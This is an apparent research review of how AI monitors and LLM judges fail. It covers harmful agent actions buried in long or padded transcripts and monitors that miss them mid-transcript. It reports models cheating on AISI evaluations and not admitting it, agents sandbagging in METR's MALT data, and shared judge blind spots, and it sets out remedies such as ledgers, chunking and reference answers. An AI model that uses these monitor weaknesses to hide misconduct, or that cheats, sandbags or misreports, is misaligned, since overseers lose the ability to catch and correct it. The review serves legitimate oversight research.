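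The monitors got a prompt similar to the one Anthropic uses to review transcripts automatically after the fact. It listed kinds of harm to look for and required a true or false answer. Martin and Roger adjusted the wording for each model until that model raised false alarms on fewer than 2% of clean transcripts.

When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the harmful actions in MonitorBench, the three models missed those actions 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcripts. These multiples depend heavily on a monitor's original miss rate. A monitor that goes from missing 1% of harmful actions to missing 30% misses 30 times as many, while one that goes from 30% to 60% misses only twice as many, although both miss about 30 more in every 100. The range therefore doesn't show which model's miss rate rose most. Martin and Roger also advise against comparing the models closely,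 because they didn't measure the false-alarm rates precisely and the models may have had different thresholds for flagging.

Monitors missed more harmful actions when harmless work also followed them. With 500,000 tokens of harmless work before the MonitorBench transcript and 100,000 after it, a monitor without extended reasoning caught only 5% of the harmful actions. The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also fell, but by much less.

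Even the obvious commands were harder to find in long transcripts, and none of the three models caught all of them. They were hardest to find in the middle, especially for a monitor without extended reasoning. Similarly, most of the models tested by He et al. detected fewer errors in the middle of financial documents.

Monitors are worst at detecting a harmful command when it is in the middle of a transcript. The amount of good work the agent did might lead a monitor to excuse the command, but it can't by itself explain this dip, because the amount is the same wherever the command appears.

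It is less clear whether the monitors got worse at telling harmful actions from clean transcripts or just became more reluctant to flag anything. If the monitor that caught 5% of harmful actions also flagged 2% of clean transcripts of the same length, its d′ was about 0.4, barely better than guessing. If it flagged only 0.1% of them, its d′ was about 1.4. Distinguishing these cases would take hundreds of clean transcripts as long as the padded ones.

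Padding a transcript tests the effects of length and position, not of surface coherence, because it adds routine work and leaves the wording of the harmful action unchanged.

### Reasoning, reminders and repeated checks

More reasoning usually helped the monitors catch more. But Opus 4.6 didn't use a larger reasoning budget when given one, and a larger budget didn't help GPT-5.4 on MonitorBench transcripts that began with padding.

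Martin and Roger noticed that the models could find an obvious command if the transcript stopped right after it, so much of the difficulty with these commands came from the text that followed. This suggested reminding the models after every tool call to look for harmful actions. The reminders helped them find the obvious commands, but not the subtler actions in MonitorBench with 300,000 tokens of padding on each side.

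Training had similarly narrow benefits. Martin and Roger fine-tuned an older model, GPT-4.1, on texts of up to 65,000 tokens. One training set contained real transcripts with harmful one-line commands added. The other contained artificial records, such as a company spending log with a policy on whose purchases needed approval.

| Change | Obvious commands | Subtler actions in MonitorBench |
|---|---|---|
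| Reminder after each tool call | Helped | Did not help |
| Training on transcripts with added commands | Large gain | No clear gain |
| Training on artificial records | Small gain | Got worse |

The first training set closely resembled the test with obvious commands. Martin and Roger suspect that training on it mainly made the model more alert to commands that look out of place, and they don't consider either set good enough to train a real monitor. Making the artificial records more varied didn't help.

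Another option is to run the monitor repeatedly while the agent works, each time on the whole transcript so far. A harmful action is then near the end of the text in at least one check. More frequent checks caught more harmful actions.

Frequent checks cost more because the monitor rereads the transcript so far each time. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions of 1,000 tokens each. A monitor that checks once at the end reads 500,000 tokens. One that checks after every 50 actions reads 2.75 million in total, and one that checks after every action reads about 125 million. Developers can reduce the cost by storing the model's computations for text it has already read, but they still pay for many more verdicts.

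Frequent checks also create more chances for a false alarm, so a fair comparison would have to report how many clean transcripts they flag.

All the harmful actions in these tests took up a short stretch of the transcript. Martin and Roger expect that monitors could have even more trouble detecting harm that builds up over many separate steps. They conclude that tests without very long transcripts probably overestimate how well monitors work.

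### Harmless transcripts that look suspicious

A long transcript can also make a monitor suspicious of harmless work. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.5, on transcripts of an agent with access to a user's email and bank account. The agent had to work out from the emails how much the user owed each of her friends and then pay them. In the harmful versions it broke the rules, for instance by paying the wrong person or using money the user had set aside for something else.

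The transcripts came from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents secretly pursue a harmful second task. Yang and colleagues added harmless searches of emails and files to produce transcripts from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. They paired each harmful transcript with a harmless one that was identical except for the violation. The monitor saw the agent's actions and their results, but not its private reasoning, and gave each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

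The suspicion gap is the difference between the average scores:

Δ = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

The gap is the average suspicion score for harmful transcripts minus the average for harmless ones, so averages of 4.2 and 2.2 give a gap of 2.0. A negative gap means that the monitor scored harmless transcripts as more suspicious, which Yang and colleagues report that standard monitors did in contexts beyond 30,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they examined most closely, the gap had shrunk almost to zero by 50,000 tokens.

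They describe this failure as paranoia, but the gap between the average scores for harmful and harmless transcripts can't show that on its own. The gap would be zero if a monitor gave every transcript a 5, and also if it gave every transcript a 1. A monitor can also become more paranoid without the gap changing. If its averages rise from 4 and 2 to 5 and 3, the gap is still 2, but a team that investigates every score of 3 or more will now investigate many harmless transcripts. The gap is closer to a measure of how well the monitor tells the two kinds of transcript apart, so the average score for harmless transcripts needs to be reported with it.

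*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that AI judges caught more errors when they reviewed more of an agent's planned actions at once, but they also rejected more sound plans.

The standard monitor's prompt may account for some of its poor performance. The prompt stated that actions without explicit authorization "are not suspicious", and that suspicion was warranted only if the agent shared sensitive information externally or used it for some other bad purpose. Although the prompt also required the monitor to check that the agent had followed instructions, a monitor could reasonably treat a payment from the wrong budget as not very suspicious. That might explain why the gap was small at every length for two of the four kinds of violation, but it wouldn't explain why the gap shrank with length for the other two.

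The short and long transcripts also differed in more than length. Added material made up more than half of the text in the longest transcripts for three kinds of violation, but only about 6% for the fourth, in which several payments together broke a limit. The longest transcripts of this fourth kind were apparently long for some other reason, so part of the decline with length may reflect differences in the underlying tasks.

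### Extracting the facts first

Yang and colleagues' remedy, ledger-based monitoring, splits the work into two stages:

1. A model reads the whole transcript and lists the relevant facts, such as what the user asked for and which payments the agent made. Its prompt describes this as neutral record-keeping and doesn't ask for a judgment.
2. A second model sees only this list, called the ledger. It compares the facts with a set of safety rules and gives the suspicion score.

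Suppose the user's instructions are at the start of a transcript and the payment that breaks them comes 40,000 tokens later. In the ledger, they might be two lines apart, so the second model only has to notice that they conflict, without first having to find them.

For Sonnet 4.5, the method kept the gap above 1.5 for most kinds of violation in transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens. According to the paper's abstract, the method restored calibration in all seven models, but the detailed results show that only one kind of violation, breaking an explicit restriction, became easier for every model to detect. Haiku 3.5, the weakest model, gained little on the more complex kinds.

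The first stage still reads the full transcript, so it can overlook the same facts as a standard monitor. The second model can't recover anything missing from the ledger. This may be why the method helped a weak model less.

The prompts also differed. The first-stage prompt was written for the kind of violation in the transcript, while the standard monitor had to look for anything suspicious, so some of the gain may come from being told what to look for. Park and colleagues' judge became much better at finding omissions once its prompt defined them, even though it had no second stage and the text was not long.

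Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, found a similar effect in short exchanges where an assistant might have leaked another customer's data. Some leaks should have been obvious, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. Telling the monitors to check whether the value was the right kind for the question raised their average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8% (guessing would score 50%). Yang and colleagues could have separated the two effects in ledger-based monitoring by giving a single-stage monitor the same specific instructions.

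The monitor also often refused to answer the standard prompt when the agent had split up a payment, apparently because it misclassified the request as one for help with money laundering. These refusals had little to do with transcript length. Haiku 4.5 refused every time on transcripts of up to 40,000 tokens and 80–87% of the time on longer ones. The neutral record-keeping prompt used to produce the ledger avoided these refusals, but the ledger could be so neutral that the second model missed the pattern and gave it a low score.

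*Parsing the Stream* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) offers related evidence that a condensed record can help. Its software keeps a running summary of an agent's work, including the files it has used and the calls it is still waiting on. AI readers answered questions about the state of 12 real sessions with 85–87% accuracy from the summary, compared with 48% from the end of the raw log. Using the summary also cost only a fifth to a seventh as much.

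The raw log was at a severe disadvantage, though. Readers saw at most 100,000 characters of it, about 1% of an average session, so they often couldn't have known the answer. They did well when asked about the user's latest request, which tends to be near the end, and badly when asked which files the agent had used over the whole run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also designed the questions around what the summary contains. The result shows that keeping information a reader would otherwise never see is useful, but not that a summary helps a monitor notice misconduct.

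### Splitting the transcript into chunks

A simpler approach is to give the monitor one part of the transcript at a time. A small experiment from August 2026 tried this with GPT-4.1 mini as the monitor. It used 553 transcripts of at most 150,000 tokens from MALT, a dataset compiled by the independent evaluator METR. Of these, 293 were harmless and the rest were labelled as some kind of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming.

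The monitor scored each transcript from 0 to 100, once as a whole and once in chunks of 20 messages. In the chunked reading, the transcript's score was its highest chunk score. Any score above 50 counted as detection. The table covers the transcripts that the monitor missed when it read them whole, and shows how many of them it caught when it read them in chunks.

| Labeled behavior | Misses recovered by chunking |
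|---|---|
| Solving only part of the problem | About 93% |
| Pretending to be a weaker model | About 86% |
| Refusing | About 45% |
| Sabotaging the task | Few |
| Reasoning about irrelevant aspects of the task | None (both methods missed all 53) |
| Giving up with resources left | None (both methods missed all 17) |

Only one transcript went the other way, with the monitor catching it whole but missing it in chunks.

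The monitor with chunks raised no false alarms on the 293 harmless transcripts, even though it uses the highest of many scores, which means one high score is enough to flag a transcript. This suggests a true false-alarm rate of no more than about 1% on transcripts like these. The additional detections therefore didn't come from flagging everything more readily.

It isn't clear that length made the monitor miss these cases. Chunking helped on shorter transcripts as well as longer ones, and both methods were better at detecting refusals in the longer transcripts. GPT-4.1 mini can also read a million tokens and, in OpenAI's tests, reliably found a single planted fact anywhere in a text of that length, though judging whether an agent is holding back is a different task from retrieving a fact. Chunking may help because each chunk contains less competing evidence that the agent is working properly.

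The 70 transcripts that both methods missed are harder to interpret. The monitor scored all of them near zero, so lowering the threshold slightly wouldn't have caught them. Human reviewers had confirmed the labels, but some describe behavior that isn't obviously deceptive. An agent that gives up may report this openly, and one that reasons about irrelevant aspects of a task may still do the task. The monitor may have detected the behavior without classifying it as sandbagging.

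The same doubt applies to the biggest gain. The agents that solved only part of the problem had been told to do so to help a user learn, and the experimenters removed those instructions before the monitor read the transcripts. Most of the other labeled behavior was also prompted, so it may differ from what agents do on their own.

Chunking probably works best when the evidence is in a few consecutive messages. It helped little with He and colleagues' financial documents, where some errors were contradictions between distant passages.

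### What operators say about missed cases

Organizations that monitor real transcripts don't know in advance which ones contain misconduct, so they can't directly count the cases their monitors miss. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deals with this. AISI gives models hacking tasks with rules about what they may do, then has an AI monitor read the transcripts for violations. Every model AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat at least sometimes.

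AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how often it missed cheating by testing it on examples that people had identified by hand. AISI still describes its published rates of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The test examples include only cheating that a person spotted, so if people and the monitor tend to overlook the same things, the estimated miss rate will be too low.

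AISI also reviews transcripts manually for its published capability results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no reported result has come from undetected cheating.

The agents' own accounts of their behavior were unreliable. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they didn't consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often didn't mention it. A monitor that looks for an admission or a stated intention will therefore miss many cases, even when the transcript is short and plain.

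In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for METR, Rein (2026) says that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left a lot of evidence in logs and in the models' reasoning. In one OpenAI incident that Rein cites, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, although the run continued for another two and a half hours. We only know about incidents that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many others went undetected.

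AISI expects monitoring to become harder. Its *Technical primer* (December 2026) says that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques "are poorly understood". AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published the same day, reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

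Unlike padding tests, which test the monitors, these findings are about the systems that monitors watch. A monitor could miss more misconduct because an agent's reasoning reveals less of it, even if the transcript is no longer than before and the monitor reads it just as carefully.

Transcripts are also becoming longer than anything in these tests. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe an AISI evaluation of AI research skills that generated almost 13 million tokens, about 16 times the length of Martin and Roger's longest padding. They argue that the range of things evaluators can reliably infer from such runs is narrowing. AI assistants can help classify what happened, but they also give evaluators many choices about how to do the analysis, which makes results harder to reproduce.

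Their software, Transect, puts the recorded events and a model's labels for them on a common timeline, and a reviewer can trace each label back to the messages it came from. In the 13-million-token run, the timeline showed a lot of operational work and manuscript writing but little sign of sustained effort to generate hypotheses. No single passage would have revealed that gap, so a monitor reading the run in separate chunks could easily have missed it.

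## Proposed causes and the evidence for each

Researchers have offered several explanations for why AI judges and monitors miss errors. Two concern how a text looks. Judges may favor familiar text, or they may have learned people's tastes in training. The other explanations would apply equally to badly written text. Several explanations could be true at once, so the most useful tests are those for which they predict different results.

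### Familiar text

A language model gives every token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. Perplexity summarizes how surprising the whole text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model. If judges favor predictable text, they should favor their own answers, but also other models' answers that are equally predictable.

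Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested GPT-4 for self-preference on pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. As judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The paper uses the difference, 0.52, as its measure of self-preference.

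A judge with no bias can also score high on this measure. Suppose GPT-4's answer is really better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and people pick the better answer 90% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with people in 855 of the 860 pairs where they chose GPT-4's answer. It would agree in only 45 of the 140 pairs where they chose the other answer, because people were wrong about the remaining 95. Its score would be 0.67. In the real data, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs, so some of the 0.52 probably arises this way.

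Wataoka and colleagues found that five of six open models favored the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the more predictable one, and four did so more strongly than people. For most of them, it made little difference whether the judge had written one of the answers, which suggests that familiarity matters more than authorship. But the researchers couldn't calculate perplexity for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, and they didn't edit any answers to make them more or less predictable. The predictable answers may also have been better in ways that the human voters gave little weight.

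Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked whether familiarity, measured by perplexity, explains why most judges favor answers in English. Each judge compared a right answer in one language with a wrong answer in another. Language still affected the judges' preferences after perplexity was taken into account, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, so familiarity is not the whole explanation. For one judge, M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between perplexity and preference was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for only about 9–16% of the variation in preference.

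Even that may be too high, because a judge that can answer a question correctly will both predict the right answer more easily and rate it higher. On the other hand, Zhou and colleagues rewrote the answers in each judge's own style and measured perplexity only on the core of the answer. That removes much of the effect of style, which matters most for surface coherence. Neither study tested whether rewriting a wrong answer in more predictable words makes a judge more likely to accept it.

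### Tastes learned from people

Judges might also inherit their biases from the human preferences used in training. If so, their biases should match the preferences in the training data, and changing the data should change the biases.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data of four reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. When only one answer in a pair used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then had the reward models and people compare answers rewritten to differ mainly in one feature.

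The reward models favoured lists about as much as people did, as expected if they inherited the preference from people. But for jargon and vague answers, their choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Across the five features tested, the correlation between a feature and an answer being chosen averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The researchers suggest that training amplifies small imbalances in the data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites similar evidence that RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference about length already in the data. Still, a preference of 54.4% is a weak explanation for so much disagreement about jargon, some of which could come from earlier training.

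Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models with extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. The average gap between the models' preference for a feature and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. This shows that preference data can change a bias, but not that it caused the bias.

Comparing reward models trained on different data is a better test. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) paired wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with right ones. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words, while the right ones came in a short version averaging 171 words and a long version averaging 477. A reward model without length bias should choose the right solution equally often whether it is short or long.

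An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance with the short version but usually chose the long one, apparently because it rewarded length. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove the preference for long answers, showed the opposite bias and sometimes chose a short wrong solution over a long right one. The bias changed direction with the data, as the inheritance explanation predicts, although the older model also had a different architecture. Similar changes in training could explain why the 2026 judges marked padded answers down while GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded them.

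The newer models still favored a confident tone. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to right answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred wrong answers without the hedge to wrong answers with it. The drop in accuracy is direct evidence that tone can make a wrong answer beat a right one. These models output a score without first reasoning in writing, so the result may not apply to judges that reason first.

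### Shared blind spots

An AI judge will probably miss an error that it would have made itself. If models share blind spots, they would probably often give the same wrong answers, and a judge would probably accept them however they are presented.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would match 13% and 33% of the time. The difference overstates how much of this agreement is specific to models, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone. But more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

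Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted shared mistakes as correct. The judge read no explanations in this test, so presentation did not cause the overestimates. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, similarly found that judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

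If judges' errors overlap, a panel of judges is worth less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

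n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The corresponding figure for people was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce less than one such item.

Differences in how hard people found the items explained little of this. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their confusions came from calling something a contradiction too readily. The models may share an interpretation of "contradiction" that differs from people's, which isn't quite the same as overlooking something.

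The overlap also appears on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Using models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two readers both accept a false claim:

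false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each reader accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each reader accepts 30% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 16.6%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 14.5%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving each reader's error rate reduces it to 6.8%.

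These two correlations come from the paper's tests of 15 open models, which used simple classifiers to read verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, the correlation averaged 0.36 for same-family pairs and 0.26 for different-family pairs. False agreement was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another type of classifier, it was slightly higher for different-family pairs.

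### Checking only the prominent part

A judge might check a text's most prominent claim and stop there if the evidence supports it. Many tests wouldn't reveal this habit, because they create false claims by changing something prominent, such as a number or the direction of a trend.

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, therefore wrote claims whose prominent part is true but which are false as a whole. In an invented example, a trial report shows that a drug lowered blood pressure in older patients and caused headaches in younger ones. The claim that patients whose blood pressure fell also got headaches uses both facts but combines them wrongly. The formula in Schwartz's physics draft was a similar error, since it was taken from a different physical system.

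The table shows the percentage of false claims that models rejected. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary false claims and the second is for claims that fail in combination.

| Judge | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94 → 89 | 93 → 91 | 93 → 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92 → 86 | 93 → 90 | 95 → 83 |
| o4-mini | 91 → 77 | 88 → 77 | 88 → 63 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 87 → 74 | 89 → 74 | 87 → 61 |

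All eight commercial models in the study did worse on the combined claims. Liu and colleagues take the drop to show that the models stop checking at the prominent part, but a judge that checked everything could also do worse because combined claims are harder to check. Models also accepted true combined claims more often than ordinary true ones, so part of the drop reflects a lower threshold for accepting claims.

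In another experiment, giving the models a list of the relevant facts didn't consistently help, so finding the facts was apparently not the main problem. Notes on how the facts fit together did help. With the final conclusions added, the models rejected nearly all the false claims about clinical trials and tables. This suggests that they often tried but failed to combine facts they already had.

Telling Gemini to list and check every part of a claim made it reject more of the false claims, but also more of the true ones. Claude's apparent advantage over Gemini also came largely from its being stricter. On clinical trials, the published rates give a d′ (a measure of how well a judge separates true claims from false ones, apart from how strict it is) of about 1.8 for Claude and 1.7 for Gemini on the combined claims, using ordinary true claims for comparison.

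The models' written reasoning somewhat supports the idea that they stop checking early. An AI grader scored how thoroughly each piece of reasoning covered the whole claim. Gemini averaged 91 out of 100 when it correctly rejected a combined claim and 65 when it wrongly accepted one. However, reasoning that rejects a claim has to mention the part that fails, which probably raises its score.

### Long texts and coherent surroundings

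Models could find information less reliably in longer text. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested this with 18 models. The researchers hid a sentence in a collection of essays or scientific papers and asked a question that the sentence answered. The models did worse as the surrounding text grew, although the sentence and question didn't change. This fits what happened when Martin and Roger padded agent transcripts.

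The researchers also compared essays and papers in their natural order with versions in which all the sentences were shuffled. The models consistently did better with the shuffled versions, even though a hidden sentence should arguably stand out more in a coherent essay, because it interrupts the argument.

This is the most direct evidence here that coherence itself can make something harder to find. But the models were looking for the answer to a question, not for an error. An error that breaks the logic of an argument could be easier to notice in coherent text, because shuffling already disrupts the logic. Shuffling also changes only the order of the sentences and leaves each one as fluent as before, so the result doesn't show whether polished sentences have the same effect. Chroma suggests that structure may affect how models distribute attention but doesn't claim to know why the difference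 occurs.

Other results suggest that monitoring should be harder than this kind of search. Performance fell faster as the text got longer when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning, and a monitor often doesn't know what the misconduct will look like. Models also did worse when the text included sentences that resembled the answer but didn't answer the question. However, the position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference, so difficulty with simple retrieval may not fully explain why monitors were worst at finding harmful commands in the middle of a transcript.

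In a more realistic test, models answered 306 questions about chat histories averaging about 113,000 tokens. They did much better when given only the relevant extracts, which averaged about 300 tokens. Reasoning before answering helped, but they still did worse with the full histories. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 said the history didn't include the dates it needed, although it did. A monitor that made the same mistake would judge a harmful transcript to be safe.

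### Missing evidence or a missing procedure

Sometimes no reader could detect an error from the transcript, because the transcript would look the same without it. For example, if an assistant gives a customer someone else's address, the reply may look exactly like a correct one.

Xu measures how much evidence the text contains with total variation distance (TV), which compares the transcripts that occur with and without a violation. It is the largest possible difference between the share of violations and the share of clean transcripts that any one rule would flag. It is 0 when the two kinds of transcript are indistinguishable and 1 when they never overlap. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations a monitor flags and the share of clean transcripts it passes, so

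balanced accuracy = 1/2 + (violations flagged − clean transcripts flagged)/2 ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

With a TV of 0.5, no monitor can score above 75%. Suppose half of the leaks give the wrong kind of value, such as a blood type instead of an address, and the other half look normal. A monitor that flags only the wrong kind of value catches 50% of leaks and passes every clean transcript, and the average of those two rates gives a score of 75%. If it also flags half of the transcripts that look normal, it catches 75% of leaks but passes only 50% of clean transcripts, and its score falls to 62.5%.

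The monitors often did much worse than the evidence allowed. When every leak involved the wrong kind of value, a 20-line program scored 100%, but nine AI models averaged 60.9%. Telling the models to check the kind of value closed much of this gap. As the bound requires, the same instruction made no real difference when the leaks were indistinguishable from normal replies.

Xu also gave monitors extra evidence, with and without a rule for using it. In one condition, the system reran the request after changing the other customer's data. If the reply changed, it must have depended on that data. The table shows average balanced accuracy.

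| Evidence available | Without a comparison rule (%) | With a comparison rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5 | 50.4 |
| A second run | 65.8 | 90.0 |
| The customer's correct stored value | 68.2 | 100 |

When the monitors had only one transcript, the rule required them to imagine a second run, which didn't help. They needed both the evidence and a procedure for using it.

The effect of length differed sharply between models. With a second run and the comparison rule, two of seven models lost up to 39 points as sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns. The other five stayed about the same or improved. The average declined smoothly, but no individual model did. Most of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results don't show how many current monitors have the problem.

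In an early version of the test, the leaked value was the larger or later of the two in 25 of 28 comparable scenarios, so a monitor could beat chance without detecting a leak. Two AI judges had approved all 40 scenarios. The bias could not be seen in any single scenario, but it was clear from a simple count across them.

### Which causes can be separated

Some of the evidence clearly separates one cause from another. Shared blind spots can't explain all of the effect of plausible explanations, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could answer all of Cai and colleagues' easy questions correctly but still accepted more wrong answers when they came with persuasive explanations. And when the text contains no evidence of a violation, reading it more carefully can't help a monitor, whatever its other weaknesses.

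Models may also miss errors because they don't check for them or because the reasoning is too hard for them, and the effects of instructions separate these two causes. Xu's monitors improved greatly when told what to check, so they could already do the check. Liu and colleagues' models mostly became stricter when told to check every part, which suggests that the reasoning itself was difficult for them.

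Familiarity and inherited taste are much harder to separate, because training on preferred answers makes a model favor their style and can also make that style more predictable to the model. Either would explain a preference for markdown. Comparing the same model before and after preference training would help, especially if researchers also measured the perplexity of each answer.

Familiarity also overlaps with shared blind spots. If a judge would make a certain mistake itself, that mistake will probably be predictable to it in another model's answer. Either cause could explain the preference for similar models that Goel and colleagues found. Researchers could separate the two by taking errors that a judge recognizes in isolation and varying only how predictable the surrounding wording is.

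## Trials of ways to make judges check content

Trials of ways to improve judges also help show why judges miss errors. If a judge catches more errors after a change that gives it no new information, it could already have caught them. The debiasing prompts that Soumik tested helped some judges but not others, and reminders, chunking and fact extraction helped monitors only with some kinds of misconduct. Other trials make larger changes to the judge's task.

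### Reference answers and sources

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, first tested LLM judges' knowledge of the task. They then had the judges mark answers with and without a reference answer, and varied where the reference appeared in the prompt. In all three languages tested, judges without a reference tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings. On a sample that people had also marked, the reversals generally agreed with the human judgments.

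The 85% is the most extreme result, and verdicts can be reversed in either direction, so it doesn't measure the share of wrong answers that the judges had passed. But *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports similarly lenient scoring. Its 12 judges rated single responses without a reference, and their scores clustered near the top of the scale.

A reference gives the judge new information, so these trials don't show that the judges could have caught the errors unaided. Sometimes no judge could, as in an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026). A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. A judge that saw only this careful-sounding reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also saw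 the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

Kumar and colleagues compared the same judges with and without source texts. On one benchmark, the source raised the balanced accuracy of three judges from 57–59% to 78–80%. Every judge with the source did better than every judge without it, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Supplying only the most relevant 11% of a source preserved 98% of the recall, so the added cost of reading can be small.

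A reference answer is a poor substitute for a source when many different outputs are acceptable. On news summaries, judges given only a correct reference summary did no better than judges given neither the reference nor the original article (55.2% against 56.5%). Giving judges the reference along with the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article alone. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

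False alarms do more damage when a model acts on them. In one experiment, a model revised its work using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, and the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Simply telling the model to revise raised the share to 87%.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped correct reference answers for wrong ones and found that judges' scores became unreliable when the reference conflicted with what they had learned in training. It may be sensible for judges to overrule a wrong reference, but the same habit could lead them to ignore a correct one where the judges themselves are mistaken. Someone also has to write the references, although one reference can be used to judge many answers to the same question.

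### Separating style from substance

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling a judge what to discount makes it better at judging content. Its benchmark, SciStyleBench, contains 600 research ideas from conference papers, each in its original form and in 14 rewrites by DeepSeek-V3.

Some versions change only the style, for example by adding words, a grand vision or a more confident tone. Others change the substance by removing supporting detail ("hollow"), introducing a logical weakness ("flawed") or adding content ("enriched"). A few do both, such as presenting a flawed idea in a confident tone. Two annotators checked a sample of the style-only versions and found that about 93% preserved the original substance.

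The Style Bias Index (SBI) measures how much style moves a judge's scores:

SBI = average of |(s(styled) − s(plain)) − (s(paraphrased) − s(plain))|

where s is the score. The plain version cancels out, which leaves the average gap between the styled version and a neutral paraphrase. Zero means that style made no difference. Because the index ignores the direction of the gap, random variation in the scores also raises it.

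The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher score to the version with better content, with ties counted as failures. The Adversarial Win Rate is the same share for pairs in which the better idea is presented plainly and the worse one persuasively.

SciStyleExtractor is a small model that reads each idea before the judge does. It writes a note that names the style, estimates how far that style departs from neutral presentation and lists what the judge should not reward. The judge then scores the original text with this note attached. On average, across four general-purpose judges and three amounts of background literature, SBI fell only from 0.566 to 0.501, while substance recognition rose from 50.4% to 75.9% and the adversarial win rate from 55.4% to 89.9%. The table gives each judge's averages without and with the extractor.

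| Judge | Style Bias Index | Substance recognized (%) | Adversarial wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 80 → 89 | 90 → 95 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 14 → 57 | 12 → 94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 46 → 88 | 57 → 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 62 → 69 | 63 → 83 |

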